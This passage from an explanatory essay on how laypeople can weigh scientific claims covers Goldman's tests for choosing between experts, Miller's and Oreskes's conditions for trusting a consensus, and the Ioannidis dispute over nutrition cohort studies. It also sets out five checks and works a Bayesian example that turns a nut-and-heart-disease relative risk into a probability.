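The feasibility test correctly identified the problem in nutrition. Trials confirmed none of the 52 observational claims that Young and Karr collected, and in the 54 matched pairs, cohorts and trials agreed on the direction of an effect about as often as expected by chance. But the verdict of "pure nonsense" is too strong, because the cohorts' estimates matched the trials' on average, and cohorts correctly showed that several vitamins do nothing for particular cancers. The verdict is fairer as a warning about claims of small benefits from single foods.

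The feasibility test doesn't justify the post's openness to extreme contrarians. If sound studies are nearly impossible, contrarians can't do them either, so the difficulty should lower our confidence in everyone's answers. The claim that cutting carbohydrate burns an extra 400 to 600 kilocalories a day did no better in trials than the vitamin claims.

For climate, the stakes test cast misleading doubt on the central claim. Most projections of global temperature matched what happened, and the critics who forecast cooling were badly wrong. The critics' objections were still worth checking, as Berkeley Earth did, but a reader who gave the two sides similar odds because of the post would have forecast poorly. The author was most scornful of research that linked climate change to every kind of harm, and that criticism has held up better. Many impact studies relied on an implausible emissions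 scenario, which was also the best-supported complaint in the Energy Department's 2025 report.

The stakes test is hard to use because both sides usually have a stake. In climate research, for example, oil companies and environmental groups both do. A stake is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't tell us which side made them. Forecasts can also fail when there is little at stake ideologically. The forecast of an earthquake at Parkfield was wrong, though nobody had much of an ideological interest in when it would strike.

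### Choosing between experts

A layperson often has to choose between two experts without being able to follow the technical argument. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

Even someone who can't judge the arguments can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating.

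Counting the experts who endorse a claim is less useful than it seems, because some may be repeating others. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 80%. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the odds multiply by 4 again and the probability rises to 94%.

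If the second expert always agrees with the first, he will endorse any claim she endorses, whether or not it is true. His endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman shows that the same holds for someone who copies her only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to copy her when she is right than when she is wrong. Adding a thousand such followers would still leave the probability at 80%.

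Studies can also agree because they share the same source of error. If ten cohort studies all compare health-conscious people with careless ones, and confounding explains their results, their agreement adds little evidence, just as agreement among ten followers of one expert adds little to that expert's opinion.

Researchers' interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to justify extra caution. Outsiders will find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

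Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence a layperson has. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction came true. Track records are less helpful in fields where outcomes are hard to check, which is where people most need help. A nutritionist who predicts that a diet will prevent heart disease and a rival who disagrees may never face a comparable test. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on this approach because it won't reliably lead laypeople to better-justified judgements. That seems too pessimistic, because an outsider who can't check an expert's record can often check the record of similar claims.

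### When a consensus is evidence

Scientists can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) describes a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that if they seemed divided, physicists would take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

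A sincere consensus can also be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Several largely unrelated influences favoured this mistake. A prominent researcher had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to promote a short course of antibiotics over acid-reducing drugs that patients took for years. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria to argue for the rival theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

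Miller argues that we can infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He sets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The scientists must share standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. The scientists must also be socially diverse, including in their sources of funding. Suppose that every kind of study found that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies had paid for all of them. The evidence would look varied, but the funding would explain the agreement better than the truth would.

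He also thinks Goldman puts too much weight on independence, because scientists who divide up a problem and rely on each other's results often do better than isolated ones. Goldman partly allows for this, since he counts an expert who critically examines a colleague's reasons as partly independent.

The case for beta-carotene in 1988 shows how easily evidence can appear to meet Miller's second condition. Evidence from diets, blood samples, mice and chemistry all suggested a benefit, but the studies of people shared the same confounding. An outsider should therefore ask whether a single flaw could explain several of the results. The evidence for global warming is less vulnerable to this problem. An error in weather station readings would not affect satellite readings, and an error in either would not affect laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

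The historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives a similar account in her book *Why Trust Science?* (2019). According to Harvard's Department of the History of Science, she argues that there is no single scientific method and that claims earn trust when other scientists vet them rigorously. She told Rosenberg, in an interview of the same name, that everyone has biases but a diverse group is more likely to expose them. In her 2004 survey of 928 papers on climate change, 75% accepted that humans were causing warming and the rest took no position.

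Oreskes also defends evidence that falls short of a trial. She told Radsken, in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, that journalists had been wrong to cast doubt on flossing because no good trials supported it. Nobody can run a double-blind trial of floss, and dentists can see that people who floss have healthier gums. She is right that the lack of a trial is not evidence that something doesn't work. But people who floss probably also brush more carefully and smoke less, so the dentists' observation has the same weakness as the vitamin studies. Flossing probably helps, mainly because it directly protects gums by removing food and plaque from between the teeth.

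She adds that although renegade scientists are sometimes right, "most of the time they are just renegades". Marshall, who was right about ulcers, is famous partly because his case was unusual. A layperson who backed every renegade would usually have been wrong.

### The dispute over nutritional epidemiology

In 2018 the medical researcher John Ioannidis, who had counted how often highly cited papers held up, made the best-known case against nutrition cohort studies. In *The Challenge of Reforming Nutritional Epidemiologic Research*, he noted that pooled cohort studies had found statistically significant links between almost every food and mortality, and he called for "radical reform". In *John Ioannidis calls for more rigorous nutrition research* (Stanford Medicine, 2018), he said researchers should largely abandon such studies and spend the money on fewer, better randomised trials.

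If most foods had no effect on how long people live and chance were the only source of error, about 5% of those foods would still show a statistically significant association with lifespan. When nearly all foods show one, either nearly every food changes how long people live or something else is producing the associations.

Besides confounding, food substitution can produce misleading associations. People who eat more of one food usually eat less of something else. If sausages shorten life and lentils have no effect on lifespan, people who fill up on lentils will eat fewer sausages and live longer, so lentils will look protective. One harmful food can create associations like this for many harmless ones.

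One of Ioannidis's proposed reforms is to analyse every measured nutrient and food together, much as geneticists scan the whole genome. Giovannucci (2019), in *Nutritional epidemiology*, objects that this breaks diet into separate variables and ignores both what researchers already know and how foods are connected. This is a good reason not to automate the analysis, but it also means that a headline about lentils alone deserves little trust.

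Ioannidis's most memorable example exaggerates the problem. He calculated that, if the associations reflected lifelong cause and effect, eating 12 hazelnuts a day would prolong life by 12 years. Adults' death rates roughly double with every eight years of age. Cohort studies typically link a daily handful of nuts to a death rate about a quarter lower, which is like being younger by

8 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 3.3 years

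To add 12 years of life, the nuts would have to cut the death rate by about 65%. A gain of three years is far smaller, but still suspiciously large for a handful of nuts.

Walter Willett, a leading nutrition researcher at Harvard, was unconvinced by Ioannidis's argument. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he argues that high-quality studies have over time given dietary guidelines a solid and consistent basis. An earlier reply to Ioannidis, *Implausible results in human nutrition research*, adds that for many questions there is little alternative to observational studies.

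Cohort studies can agree because they share the same confounding, as with meat, and the lack of a trial doesn't make their evidence any stronger. Ioannidis's remedy of running trials has limits too, because detecting a 10% reduction in the death rate takes about 2,800 deaths. Trials can therefore answer only a few of the most important questions, though they can answer some very well, as the salt-substitute trial did.

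*The Appearance of Validity in Nutrition Science* (2026) blames interpretation more than method. Researchers often analyse their data correctly by current standards, then draw conclusions that the methods can't support. If so, readers can correct for much of the problem now by placing less confidence in the same results.

### Five checks, in order

An outsider can use the following checks to judge a claim. They are in this order because passing a later check can't make up for failing an earlier one. For example, reanalysing bad measurements will not help.

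1. How did researchers measure the outcome and its supposed cause? Deaths are easy to count, while memories of last year's meals are not reliable. If the outcome is only a stand-in, such as the level of a vitamin in the blood, has changing it ever been shown to change what people care about?
2. Do independent methods agree? Methods are independent if a flaw in one would not affect the other. A cohort study and a randomised trial come much closer to this than two cohort studies do.
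3. Could the claim have failed? No experiment could refute the claim that a tea "supports wellness". The claim that people who drink it will catch fewer colds this winter than people who drink ordinary tea could easily fail, so it deserves more credit if it succeeds, especially if someone published it in advance.
4. How have claims of this type fared? About half of the social science findings in the largest replication project held up, and results that only just reached significance usually do worse.
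5. Does the result survive reanalysis? If adjusting for a crude measure of smoking halves an association, a better measure might remove the rest. A result that appears in only one of many reasonable analyses deserves little confidence.

*Some heuristics I use for deciding how much I trust scientific results* (2024) gives a similar list, with experimental evidence at the top. Its author, an economist by training, also trusts results that people rely on when mistakes are serious and easy to notice. For instance, governments and companies stake billions on the theory of auctions and would soon find out if it were badly wrong. Mistakes must be easy to notice for this test to work. Millions of Americans once took vitamin E, but none of them could tell whether it was protecting their hearts.

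The economist admits to not having tested that list, and nobody has tested these five checks as a set either. There is good evidence that past success rates and the strength of a result help predict replication. But in the 2025 comparison of cohorts and trials, formal ratings of study quality did not predict whether the two would agree, so a high score on a checklist can't replace a record of success.

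### Turning a cohort result into a probability

The sceptical reader of the nut story could get her numbers as follows. Suppose the cohort study reported a relative risk of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.92. On a log scale, the estimate is ln 0.80, or −0.223. The interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is

(ln 0.92 − ln 0.70) / 3.92 ≈ 0.070

The estimate is 3.2 standard errors from zero. If chance were the only possible source of error and the reader had no other information, she could be 99.9% sure that nuts reduce heart disease.

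She then allows for the usual disagreement between cohorts and trials. In the matched pairs described earlier, this had a variance of about 0.05 on the log scale, over and above chance. Variances from independent sources add up:

0.070² + 0.05 ≈ 0.055

The square root is 0.234, so the estimate is now only 0.223/0.234 = 0.95 standard deviations from zero. In a normal distribution, that gives an 83% chance of a real benefit.

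So far she has treated a halving of heart disease as being as plausible in advance as a 2% reduction. Most foods probably have small effects, so she adds a prior, meaning what she would have believed without the study. She assumes that true effects on the log scale are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts about 95% of true relative risks between 0.82 and 1.22.

The best estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the study, and the less certain one gets less weight. The study's weight is

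0.1² / (0.1² + 0.055) ≈ 0.154

The prior is centred on zero, so the best estimate is 0.154 × (−0.223), or −0.034, which is a relative risk of about 0.97. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of

√(0.01 × 0.055 / (0.01 + 0.055)) ≈ 0.092

The estimate is 0.37 of these standard deviations from zero, which gives a 65% chance of benefit, up from 50% under her prior. The chance of a reduction of at least 10% has risen from 15% to 22%.

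Her answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Standard deviation of true effects | 95% of true relative risks | Best estimate | Chance of any benefit | Chance of at least a 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.99 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.97 | 65% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 0.91 | 73% | 47% |
| No prior | Any value | 0.80 | 83% | 69% |

The centre of the prior matters too. If trials of similar foods had led her to expect a 5% reduction, the chance of benefit would be about 80%. Under all of these priors, every food has at least a tiny effect. If she thinks instead that half of foods do nothing to heart disease, and that the effects of the others have a standard deviation of 0.1, the study raises the chance of benefit only from 25% to 32%.

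Someone who defends the study can also fairly question the 0.05, because some of the disagreement between cohorts and trials comes from faults in the trials. If half of it does, the cohort deserves more weight and the 65% becomes 74%. Newspapers report only striking results, but that doesn't justify a further discount, because a realistic prior already corrects for it by pulling extreme estimates towards zero.

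Two people who disagree about nuts can use this calculation to find out why. They may have different priors or trust cohort studies to different degrees, and they can look for evidence on either question.

The calculation also shows which new evidence would be worth collecting. A much larger cohort of the same kind, even with no random error, would raise the chance of benefit only from 65% to 66%, because the doubt about cohorts would remain. A good trial with 1,600 cases of heart disease would have a standard error of about 0.05. If it found a relative risk of 0.90, the chance of benefit would rise to 98%. If it found 1.00, the chance of benefit would fall only to 57%, because a tiny benefit would still be slightly more likely than a tiny harm. However, the chance that the risk is reduced by at least 10% would drop to about 1%.
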